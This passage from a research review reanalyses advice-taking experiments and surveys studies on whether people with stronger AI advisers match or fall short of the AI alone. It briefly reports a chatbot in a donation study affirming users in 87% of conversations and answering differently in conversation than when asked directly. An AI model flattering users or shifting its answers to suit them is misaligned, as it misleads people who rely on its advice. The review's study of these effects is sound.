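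The gain of 21.5 points in the first experiment probably overstates the benefit. Participants' first answers, given before they saw any advice, were significantly less accurate with the Enhanced Agent than with the Alter Ego (34.0% against 38.6%). Only final answers earned money in these trials, so participants may have tried less hard at first when they knew a better adviser would follow. But there was no such difference in the second experiment, and the first result may be due to chance. Final accuracy is a safer comparison. It was higher with the Enhanced Agent than with the Alter Ego by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 9.3 points in the second. These differences are more consistent than the two augmentation figures.

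The average synergy with the Enhanced Agent was 1.3 points in the first experiment and 0.1 in the second, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Based on the spread of individual results, the 95% confidence intervals are about −2 to 5 points and −2 to 2 points, so an average advantage of more than a few points over the adviser is unlikely. Individual results had a standard deviation of 11 points in the first experiment, where one participant finished 21 points below the adviser and another 31 points above, and 8 points in the second. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points over 78 trials, so people really did differ, but the extreme scores are partly luck.

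### An error in the synergy figures

The synergy figures reported for the Alter Ego cannot be right. Synergy is measured against the better of the person and the AI, each working alone, so it can never exceed augmentation, which is measured against the person alone. Yet the reported synergy is 10.5 points and the reported augmentation is only 6.1.

The figures make sense if Introzzi subtracted the adviser's accuracy in every case, even when the participant was better. The Alter Ego would then have been right 34.0% of the time in the first experiment and 40.3% in the second, and the Enhanced Agent 54.1% and 59.2%. The gaps between the two advisers would be about 20 and 19 points, close to the intended 20, which supports this reading.

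The Alter Ego was therefore 4 or 5 points less accurate than the participants it was supposed to match. The program built it from the trials that participants did alone, and they presumably improved with practice. Measured properly, synergy with the Alter Ego was at most about 6 points. People probably achieved synergy with an adviser of roughly their own ability, as participants did in the earlier study by Zonca and colleagues, but less than the thesis reports.

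Practice also reduced the Enhanced Agent's lead over participants' first answers in the second experiment, to about 15 points of accuracy instead of the 20 implied on the screen. In the first experiment the lead was the full 20 points, because participants' first answers in the Enhanced Agent's block were no better than when they had worked alone.

### How people kept up with a better adviser

People can match a much better adviser while moving less than halfway towards its advice. This may seem odd, because in the earlier example, where the person's typical error was 10 and the AI's was 5, the person had to give the advice a weight of at least 0.6 to do as well as the AI.

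Part of the explanation is that the task counts any answer within 10 degrees of the truth as accurate, so a compromise between two wrong answers can be right. Suppose the dots move at 50 degrees, the participant answers 62 and the adviser answers 36. Both are wrong, but a participant who moves halfway ends at 49 and is right. Compromise can also make a participant miss the adviser's correct answer. If the adviser says 50 and the participant says 80, the halfway point is 65, which is wrong.

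The program also made compromise unusually effective. It chose the direction of each of the adviser's errors at random, so when the person and the adviser were both wrong, they were on opposite sides of the truth about half the time. Their errors were related only in that some trials were harder for both. If they had tended to err in the same direction, people would probably have finished below the Enhanced Agent.

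Participants also gave some pieces of advice more weight than others. Zonca and colleagues found that people move further toward advice when the adviser sounds surer than they are, and slightly more so when the adviser's confidence is more informative than their own. Even without that slight increase, giving more weight to confident advice would be more useful with the Enhanced Agent, because its confident answers are more often right. People may therefore benefit from an adviser's sensitivity even if they respond to it only weakly.

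Introzzi suggests that synergy is hard to reach when the adviser's abilities overlap with the person's, since neither has much to add. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit these experiments well, because the adviser's and participant's errors had independent directions and there was probably room for improvement. In the earlier study, the Bayesian model did about 6 points better than an adviser that was more accurate than the participant but no more sensitive. An ideal user of the Enhanced Agent should also have been able to outperform that agent. Participants could have reached the same average accuracy as they did by copying all of the adviser's answers.

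### Too little weight, and sometimes too much

Influence was 0.14 higher with the Enhanced Agent than with the Alter Ego in the first experiment and 0.09 higher in the second. In the earlier study, the Bayesian model raised influence by 0.17 when only accuracy increased, by 20 points. People seem to have made the same two errors as in that study, egocentric discounting and the global-to-local deficit. Introzzi reports that the discounting did not shrink with the better adviser.

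The separate analysis of 82 participants implies that roughly three quarters of the total error came from giving advice too little weight and one quarter from giving it too much. Across both advisers, influence was on average 0.18 below what the model recommended. The average optimality index was 0.655, so the average gap regardless of direction was 0.345. The two gaps would be equal if people had always given advice too little weight. Telling people to trust the adviser more would therefore correct many of their decisions but make others worse.

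The optimality index was 0.036 higher with the Enhanced Agent in the first experiment and 0.028 lower in the second. Both differences are statistically significant, so the index does not show whether people use a better adviser more or less effectively than an equal one. Introzzi concludes from the first experiment that the better adviser improved the use of advice and describes the second result as a mild reduction.

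The statistics make both results look firmer than they are. Introzzi's model lets participants differ in their average optimality but assumes that the better adviser affects everyone equally. If some people make better use of that adviser than of their Alter Ego and others make worse use of it, the average effect depends on who took part. The test in the first experiment used more than 4,000 trials from only 44 people. The thesis also gives inconsistent averages for the second experiment, with an overall index of 0.654 in one analysis and 0.679 in another, a gap almost as large as the effect of the adviser. The same statistical weakness applies to the increase in influence, but that increase is much larger and appears in both experiments.

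The Enhanced Agent was wrong in more than 40% of trials, and participants saw the true direction every time, but they still followed it more than the Alter Ego. Introzzi contrasts this with algorithm aversion, the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. The contrast is weakened because participants had read on the screen how often the adviser would be right, so they expected errors, and because they had no human adviser to compare it with. Still, the experiments show that visible errors don't stop people from using a better adviser when they know its error rate in advance.

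Participants' confidence in their final answers hardly depended on which adviser they had. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with the Enhanced Agent, but confidence was the same in the first experiment and only 0.9 points higher in the second. People were overconfident in their final answers by about 13 points with the Alter Ego and 2 with the Enhanced Agent in the first experiment, and by 16 and 7 in the second. The gap was smaller with the Enhanced Agent because people's answers were more accurate, not because they judged those answers better. Someone who hears only a person's final confidence therefore could not tell whether the advice was excellent or mediocre.

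### Higher stakes

Offering more money made people slower but no more accurate.

| | Experiment 1, low stake | Experiment 1, high stake | Experiment 2, low stake | Experiment 2, high stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the final decision | 3.56 s | 4.31 s | 3.51 s | 3.68 s |
| Influence | 0.412 | 0.416 | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Optimality index | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.658 |
| Final accuracy | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.1% | 55.3% |
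| Final confidence | 58.0% | 56.0% | 66.4% | 65.9% |

The differences in time are significant in both experiments, and the drop in confidence is significant in the first. No other difference is significant in either experiment. When Introzzi pooled the data, high stakes raised the optimality index by about 0.016 but did not detectably improve accuracy. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 0.05 in the index, so these stakes are unlikely to have a large benefit.

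The first experiment tests fairly cleanly whether effort improves how people weigh advice. Participants saw the stake only after the dots had disappeared and they had given their first answer, so any extra effort had to go into the final decision. They spent three quarters of a second longer on it and did no better. In the second experiment, where the stake was predictable, participants spent only about 0.2 seconds longer. Introzzi suggests that unpredictable changes in the stake are themselves tiring.

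However, the real stakes were much smaller than €20. Participants were paid the average result of their high-stakes trials plus the average result of their low-stakes trials. If half the trials after an initial low-stakes period had high stakes, as the design implies, getting a high-stakes trial right instead of wrong was worth about €0.50 in the first experiment and about €0.38 in the second. A low-stakes trial was worth about €0.02 in both. Total pay could not exceed €25, and everyone was guaranteed at least a small fee for taking part.

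High stakes were therefore about 20 times larger than low ones, but neither was large. Introzzi notes that ethical rules prevented real losses and that participants saw no running total of their earnings, though seeing one might have made the money matter more to them. The results are evidence against using modest bonuses to improve advice taking, but they provide little evidence about surgeons or investors, who may have a great deal to lose.

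Replacing the Alter Ego with the Enhanced Agent raised final accuracy by 9 to 11 points, while higher pay changed it by about one point at most. People also took 0.3 seconds longer with the Enhanced Agent in the first experiment and 0.2 seconds longer in the second.

### Who benefits most

The reasoning test had 36 puzzles in which participants had to find the shape missing from a pattern. Introzzi split participants into above-average and below-average scorers and concluded that the better adviser helped the low scorers more, but whether this is true depends on the comparison used.

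Advice in general did not close the accuracy gap between low and high scorers. Across both advisers in the first experiment, low scorers improved from 32.8% to 45.8% and high scorers from 39.3% to 53.3%. Low scorers gained more relative to their starting accuracy (40% against 36%), but high scorers gained more percentage points (14 against 13). In the second experiment, the relative gains were almost equal, and high scorers again gained slightly more percentage points (10.9 against 9.2).

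Low scorers benefited more from having the Enhanced Agent instead of the Alter Ego. In the first experiment, it raised their final accuracy from 38.3% to 54.0% and high scorers' from 50.4% to 56.3%, shrinking the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2. In the second experiment, the relative improvements were 23% for low scorers and 13% for high scorers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

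These results partly offset the "triple burden" described earlier, in which less accurate people also judge their own accuracy less well and use advice less well. Among the 82 participants, those with higher reasoning scores weighed advice slightly better, with a correlation of 0.23. But low scorers have more to gain from an adviser that is much better than they are, and this seems to have made up for weighing the advice less well.

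The experiments may understate how much a real AI would narrow such gaps. Each Enhanced Agent was meant to be 20 points better than its own participant, so good participants got better advisers than poor ones. A real AI usually gives everyone advice of the same quality. If it is right 80% of the time, it is 40 points ahead of someone who is right 40% of the time and 10 points ahead of someone who is right 70%.

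Higher stakes had no such equalising effect. In the first experiment, they lowered low scorers' final accuracy by 0.9 points and raised high scorers' by 0.4 points. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with relative changes of −5.3% and +2.6%, but the interaction was not significant there. Pressure may hinder people who already find the task hard, but the evidence is weak.

### How much came from accuracy alone

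The Enhanced Agent differs from the Alter Ego on all three traits, so the experiments cannot show which of them helped. All of the benefit might have come from accuracy. To test this, the experiments would have needed an adviser as accurate as the Enhanced Agent but no better than the Alter Ego on the other two traits.

The closest substitute for an adviser that is better on every trait is the more accurate adviser in the second experiment of Zonca and colleagues. This adviser's mean confidence and sensitivity matched the participant's. Participants also saw its traits on a screen.

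| | More accurate adviser | Enhanced Agent, experiment 1 | Enhanced Agent, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's lead over first answers | 21 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Gain from advice | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Final accuracy minus adviser's | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |

(The Enhanced Agent's lead is an estimate based on the corrected reading of the synergy figures.)

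People came closer to matching the Enhanced Agent than the adviser that was only more accurate. If the difference is real, it probably comes from sensitivity rather than calibration. The 82 participants in the analysis were on average 58% confident in their first answers and 43% accurate. The Enhanced Agent was right between 54% and 59% of the time and its stated confidence matched its accuracy, so on average it was about as confident as the participants. An adviser with the same accuracy and the participants' average confidence would therefore also have been almost perfectly calibrated. For the typical participant, the Enhanced Agent's only important advantage over such an adviser was that its confidence was about twice as informative. Individuals varied widely, and the difference in calibration would have been larger for someone who was very overconfident or underconfident.

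Sensitivity may therefore have been worth about 4 or 5 points, but the comparison is too loose to establish this. The two studies had different participants, and those in the earlier study met seven advisers instead of two, which may have made it harder to keep track of how good each one was. They also earned money for accurate first answers, and the program updated each adviser before every block to keep pace with the participant's progress. In the second thesis experiment, the Enhanced Agent's lead had shrunk to about 15 points, which made it easier to match. A difference of 4 points between groups of about 45 people could also easily be due to chance.

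The same figures give a rough first answer to whether the benefits of the traits add up. In the earlier study's second experiment, people gained 17 points with the more accurate adviser, 15 with the highly sensitive one and an average of between 9 and 10 with the four advisers that matched them on accuracy and did not have high sensitivity. Accuracy therefore added about 7.5 points and sensitivity about 5.5. Adding both to the gain of about 6 points with the Alter Ego predicts a gain of about 19 with the Enhanced Agent. The observed gains were 21 and 15. There is no sign that combining the traits has a large additional effect, good or bad. But the two observed gains differ from each other by more than either differs from the prediction, so the data could easily hide a moderate effect. The prediction is also somewhat too high because the highly sensitive adviser in the earlier study had a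 correlation of 0.7, not 0.5.

### An experiment that would separate the traits

The simplest improvement to Introzzi's design would be to add a third adviser with the Enhanced Agent's accuracy and mean confidence but the participant's own sensitivity. Comparing participants' accuracy with this adviser and with the Enhanced Agent would show how much informative confidence contributes, in the same people on the same task. With 78 trials per adviser, luck alone gives each person's difference in accuracy a standard deviation of about 8 points. Researchers would need at least 30 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 4 points, and perhaps twice as many if people differ in how much they benefit.

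The three traits are hard to separate because calibration depends on accuracy and mean confidence. If a participant is right 43% of the time and 58% confident on average, an adviser that is 20 points more accurate but equally overconfident would have to be right 63% of the time and 78% confident. People follow advisers more when they sound sure, so the experiment described earlier, with one adviser for every combination of matching or beating the participant on each trait, would not separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of sounding confident.

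A better approach is to give each participant advisers whose accuracy and mean confidence vary separately, and to treat calibration as the match between the two.

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 43% | calibrated |
| 43% | 63% | overconfident by 20 points |
| 63% | 43% | underconfident by 20 points |
| 63% | 63% | calibrated |

Each would come in two versions, one with the participant's own sensitivity and one with a correlation of 0.5, which makes eight advisers. The Alter Ego could be a ninth, for comparison with earlier results.

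Suppose that, at a given level of sensitivity, influence is 0.34 with the first adviser in the table, 0.40 with the second and 0.42 with the third. More confidence then adds 0.06 and more accuracy adds 0.08. If people respond to confidence and accuracy separately and don't care whether they match, influence with the fourth adviser should be 0.48. A clearly higher figure, such as 0.54, would mean people give extra weight to advisers whose confidence fits their accuracy. Comparing the two versions of each adviser would show how much sensitivity adds to influence, and whether it adds more when the adviser is also more accurate and better calibrated.

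The researchers would need to update the advisers before each block, so that participants don't narrow the gap through practice, and to pay participants for their first answers as well as their final ones. They should also report how accurate the Bayesian model would have been with each adviser. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell whether a small gain from sensitivity meant that people ignored sensitivity or that there was little to gain from it.

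The experiment is also worth repeating with a different kind of judgment. Introzzi's participants were mostly young adults who saw the dots for half a second and had no reasons to examine, either their own or the adviser's. Someone deciding about a loan or a diagnosis can look at the evidence again and may know something the adviser does not. Researchers could also have the adviser and the participant make the same mistakes on some trials, to test whether people can still do as well as a better adviser when a compromise no longer cancels their errors.

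## What happens when real AI systems outperform the people they advise

People usually do better with advice from a stronger AI system than they do alone, but worse than the AI would do alone. Participants in Introzzi's dot experiments did as well as a better adviser, but they had advantages that users of real systems seldom have. They knew how good the adviser was, they saw the right answer after every trial, and the adviser's errors fell in random directions.

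### Two meta-analyses

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64, so the average person with AI did better than about three quarters of people without it. But people with AI fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

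That average combines two opposite results. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the people were stronger, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. An adviser that is better on every trait belongs to the second group. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while people and AI together did better at creating content. It also notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

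The shortfall persists with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI and use almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). People gained much more from AI that was stronger than they were.

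The estimate of the shortfall uses only 171 of those results, about 9%, because relatively few of the experiments measured how well the AI did alone. Without that score, nobody can tell whether an advised person improved on the AI's answers or made them worse. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Comparing advised people with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, is slightly unfair when the two scores are close, because the higher one is partly luck, but this matters little when the AI is far ahead.

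### Experiments that withhold the right answers

People can't learn that an AI is better than they are if nobody tells them who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any participants the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

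They then compared studies with and without this feedback. The figures, again in Hedges' g, show how much better or worse people with AI performed than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 results. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The effect kept the same direction when Berger, Burton and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, one at a time.

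If participants don't know how good the AI is and never find out, it may be reasonable for them to stick to their own opinion, even if that makes them less accurate. Berger, Burton and colleagues cite a related argument by Hullman and colleagues that in many such experiments, even an ideal reasoner could not work out the correct response. The meta-analyses therefore describe people who have little information about their adviser, as is probably true of most users. They are weaker evidence about what people could do with more information.

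Feedback may not be enough for people to outperform a much better adviser, though. Introzzi's participants received feedback on every trial and still only matched the adviser, on average.

### Person, AI and advised person compared

Four experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI's advice. In one chapter of the thesis, Introzzi had people estimate house prices with help from Google's Gemini. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students check debt cases for a court. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions from nine collections, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as judging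 whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous.

| Study | Measure | Person alone | Advised person | AI alone | Confidence recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introzzi | average error | £125,411 | £81,970 | £66,250 | no |
| Worledge and colleagues | accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% | people's only |
| Xu and colleagues | accuracy | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% | people's and AI's |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% | people's and AI's |
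| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | accuracy | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% | people's and AI's |

(The court figures are averages over seven legal requirements. The figures for Xu and colleagues cover only the questions on which the AI was least confident. Those for Shi and colleagues are for committees of three people.)

The AI was more accurate than people in all four, but none shows that it was better on every trait. Gemini gave prices without any confidence, and the court assistant only marked each requirement as satisfied or not. In the safety tasks, the AI's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. On the deception questions of Xu and colleagues, the AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

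### House prices: a large lead

About 40 people in the UK took part in Introzzi's experiment. They saw photographs and a description of each London home and estimated its asking price, which was always between £250,000 and £750,000. They priced 20 homes alone and 40 with an estimate and explanation from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They never learned the true prices.

The advice reduced their average error by about £43,000, nearly three quarters of the gap between their error and Gemini's. Whether they saw the advice before or after making their own estimate made no significant difference.

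People followed Gemini more closely than participants in the dot task followed the better adviser. Their estimates were on average about £129,000 away from Gemini's without advice and about £42,000 away with it. That closed roughly two thirds of the gap, compared with an influence of between 0.43 and 0.49 in the dot task. The photographs may have left people with little confidence in their own figure, or Gemini's reasons may have persuaded them, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

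If everyone had moved two thirds of the way toward Gemini's estimate on every home, and if their errors had been unrelated to Gemini's, their average error would have been about £61,000 by the weighting formula, low enough to beat Gemini. It was £82,000, probably because some people barely moved and because the errors were related. Both people and Gemini overpriced cheap homes and underpriced expensive ones, and a seller who asks an odd price will mislead both in the same direction.

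Introzzi used a clustering method to sort participants into groups with similar results. Two groups emerged.

| Group | Error alone | Error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimators | £96,883 | £84,544 |
| Weaker estimators | £141,869 | £80,484 |

With advice, the weaker and stronger estimators did about equally well. Participants who followed Gemini closely ended up about £30,000 from its estimates and reduced their error by about £51,000. The others stayed about £82,000 away and reduced their error by only £17,000. The weaker estimators tended to rely more on Gemini.

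Some of this catching up comes from the method, because anyone who was unlucky with the first 20 homes would land in the weaker group and then seem to improve. The same problem affects a finer division into five groups. One small group's average error rose from £75,750 without advice to £91,593 with it. Introzzi thinks the advice misled these people, but they may instead have been lucky at first.

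People who used AI chatbots more often were less likely to follow Gemini closely, with each step up a four-step scale of use lowering the odds by about 79%. Introzzi suggests that frequent users have seen more AI mistakes, but had no data to test this. If the pattern holds in larger samples, experience with AI may make people rely less on it even when it clearly outperforms them.

AI decision makers, like people, can fall short of a better adviser. When Introzzi repeated the task with Gemini as the decision maker, Gemini improved with advice from a more accurate artificial adviser but did not outperform it.

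### Court filings: a small lead

A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a claim. In a debt case, the creditor must still meet requirements such as proving that it owns the debt. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each debt case, and they miss some defects. In a sample of 92 cases that had all ended in judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to have prevented it.

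They trained 66 law students to check such cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages it was based on. On whether the filing proved the date of the last payment, students working alone were right 78% of the time, students with the assistant 88%, and the assistant itself 87%. Advised students were more accurate than the assistant by one to three percentage points on six requirements and less accurate by two on the seventh. Overall, they at least matched the assistant, with a one-point lead that is not statistically significant.

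One reason is that the assistant was only about four points better than the students. Assuming independent errors, the students could meet the earlier condition for beating an adviser by rejecting wrong recommendations only about 1.7 times as often as correct ones. The quotations also made mistakes easier to find, because a student who doubted a date could check the quoted line instead of searching some 55 pages.

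Accuracy is a poor summary of this task, though, because most filings met the requirements. Someone who approved everything would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as the advised students, but would have caught no defects. Each group made about 1,430 judgments, 89 of which concerned a real defect. Based on the reported error rates, students working alone missed about 22 of these defects and wrongly rejected about 144 valid items, while advised students missed about 14 and wrongly rejected about 76. The assistant therefore reduced both kinds of error, but most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections.

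With the assistant, students' accuracy rose by 5 points, while their confidence rose by about 2, which is not statistically significant. In the dot experiments, too, good advice made people more accurate but hardly more confident.

### Rejecting correct answers

Someone who accepts every answer from an AI does exactly as well as the AI. So when people see a finished answer and decide whether to use it, they can do worse than the AI only through under-reliance, while over-reliance can only keep them from doing better.

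This matters for the meta-analyses because too much trust in AI can't explain why people given a stronger AI's answer to a simple decision do worse than that AI. Yet too much trust is often what researchers and journalists worry about most. The price experiment shows the same thing on a small scale, since the people who relied little on Gemini gained least. In the pooled data of Berger, Analytis and colleagues described earlier, people who disagreed with the AI rejected its advice in two thirds of the cases where it was correct.

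The argument doesn't hold when the person also has to supply the facts. In all four experiments, the AI worked from prepared material. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has to describe it, and may leave out the new medicine that caused it. If the chatbot gives a worse answer as a result, even a user who trusts it completely will do worse than the AI would in a test.

### Accepting mistakes

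Over-reliance does more harm when the AI is wrong on cases that the person would have got right, but such cases can be rare. In the study by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions, while groups of three to five people answering by majority vote were right on 49.9%. The groups were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. That means the groups were right on about 60% of the questions the AI got right but only about 29% of those it got wrong, which limited how often they could correct it.

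Xu and colleagues then focused on the questions the AI was least confident about. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which is not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. With this advice, people scored 38.3% and the AI scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested.

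The researchers take the difference between 17.4 and 5.3 as a sign of over-reliance. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who trusted the AI too much should have become less accurate where it was wrong, and these people did not. They may instead have used good suggestions well and gained little from bad ones. But they also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, which was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

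Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help on 3,957 safety tasks and found that people became less accurate when the AI was wrong. Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and people chose one or gave their own. Gemini broke each task into parts, filled in the parts it had high confidence in and left the rest to the person. When Sonnet's usual answer was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with its help. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. When the AI was right, Sonnet's help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and Gemini's raised it by 11.5.

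The table turns these results into shares of all tasks, in percentage points.

| | Sonnet, people alone | Sonnet, with help | Gemini, people alone | Gemini, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |

Help made people's answers more like the AI's. They were wrong less often when the AI was right, but they also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. With Sonnet, they gained 4.8 points from the first change and lost 5.6 from the second, so they ended up slightly worse off. With Gemini, they gained 7.3 points and lost 5.2, so they ended up better off.

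In these tasks the AI was only one to three percentage points more accurate than people, so becoming more like it could hardly help. An AI that is right in 95 of 100 cases makes only five mistakes that people could copy, while a person who is right 60% of the time would make 40 alone. Over-reliance therefore threatens accuracy less as the AI's lead grows, but the AI's remaining mistakes can still be the ones that matter most. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, while it rose on safe plans. People had become more willing to approve plans, which is worse overall if an unsafe plan does much more damage than a needless rejection.

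Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Some of the harm also came from an adviser weaker than the version used for comparison. On one set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points with suggestions from a version of Sonnet that could not search the web, while the version used for comparison could.

People were also bad at finding the right answer among Sonnet's suggestions. When its top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another was right, those who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. People can't have been deferring to Sonnet's ranking, because the suggestions appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each. The most likely explanation is that the wrong answers Sonnet ranks highest also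 seem right to people, especially when they come with a plausible reason. If so, warning people not to trust the AI too much would do little good, because the wrong answer would still look right to them.

According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that people with AI did not outperform the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study tested cases unlike those the AI was trained on, where people might be expected to contribute most.

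### Checking less

An adviser can also change how hard people work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants planned events such as a staff retreat and a camping trip, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each plan, which is an especially hard error to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

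In the first of the two studies, people chose whether to ask for advice, and those who asked were less confident in themselves beforehand. They may have been worse planners to begin with. In the second, the researchers assigned advice at random, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This differs from the court and dot experiments, where confidence hardly changed. A long, fluent plan may make people feel more capable in a way that a line on a screen or a short recommendation does not.

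Checking less is partly sensible. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and finds half of all mistakes. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 answers, 100 minutes of checking will find 10 mistakes. If it is right on 98, the same work will find one. Someone with other things to do should spend less time checking the better AI, unless the mistakes are very harmful.

People who stop forming their own opinion have nothing to compare the advice with. In Introzzi's first dot experiment, participants' first answers were less accurate when they knew a better adviser would follow, though the second experiment did not replicate this. The way an AI presents its help can also keep people from forming their own opinion. In one set of tasks used by Shi and colleagues, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. The raters mostly reviewed its answers and had little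 to work out for themselves. Xu and colleagues found that wrong suggestions were most distracting in tedious tasks, where people used them as a shortcut.

The law students with an assistant spent about a quarter less time on each requirement and still made fewer errors. They saved time because the quotations made checking quicker, while the event planners had nothing to help them find the missing step.

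### High regard without influence

People can think highly of an AI adviser without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The winner's money would actually be divided as they had decided.

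Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Both differences were close to one standard deviation, so the AI's average rating was higher than about four fifths of the ratings of human advisers. Yet participants who talked to the AI donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations is statistically significant, but the evidence that the AI had no effect is weak, and it may have reduced donations slightly.

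The AI gave people little reason to change, so this doesn't show that they ignored advice they admired. When the AI suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons, which may be why people rated it so well. Its agreement may have contributed too, since people rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative.

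There is also no correct amount to donate, so the experiment measured none of the three traits. It shows how people regard an AI that seems superior, but not how they treat one that actually is superior.

Maier and colleagues also didn't instruct the chatbot to persuade anyone. They explained the lottery to it, said that a user would ask for advice, and told it to stay on topic. A chatbot told to argue for a particular amount might have had more influence, even if people thought no better of it.

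The donation experiment also raises a problem for comparisons with "the AI alone". When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity all 20 times. In conversation with users, it suggested giving little more than a third of that. A chatbot that adapts to its user may therefore give different answers in conversation than in a test, and its test score may overstate how much of its ability the user can draw on.

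## What improves the use of a better adviser, and who should decide

People who have a better adviser lose accuracy mainly by rejecting too much of its advice. Two remedies have done little so far. People weighed the advice hardly any better when they were told how good the adviser was, and higher pay mostly made them slower. Other remedies change when the advice appears, what people see with it, or how the final answer is reached.

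### Advice before or after a first opinion

Most of the experiments described so far use a sequential design, in which people answer before they see the advice. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the case, as when a doctor opens a scan that a program has already marked.

Whether people see the adviser's estimate before or after making their own could matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one considers. People who start from their own estimate may hold on to it, which would explain some egocentric discounting. Introzzi tested the effect of order in the house-price experiment. Participants priced 20 homes with Gemini's estimate beside the photographs, and 20 with its estimate shown on a second page after they had given their own. Introzzi expected them to follow Gemini more closely and be more accurate when its estimate came first, but they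 did neither. The order also made no difference to performance when an AI model replaced the human decision maker.

Introzzi planned the experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely in this task, though other tasks may differ. Introzzi cites one study that found delaying the advice made people more accurate and another that found no overall difference.

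Whether people see a superior adviser's answer before or after giving their own seems to matter little for accuracy, so other considerations can decide the order. If anchoring were strong, showing the advice first would be better, because people would stay close to the better estimate. Answering first takes longer, but it keeps people in practice and gives them something to compare with the advice. Berger and colleagues point to early evidence from education that students can learn less when they lean on AI, and can benefit from it when they first try the problem themselves.

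### Telling people what the adviser can see

People who know that an adviser is better in general often fail to apply this to the case at hand. They may more easily recognise that the adviser has better information about one case. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, tested this with pictures of jars. A side view is best for counting disks, for example, and a view from above is best for counting cylinders. In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the number of objects from one angle, then saw an adviser's estimate and viewing angle. The researchers told 75 of them that the adviser was an AI, although all the advice came from people.

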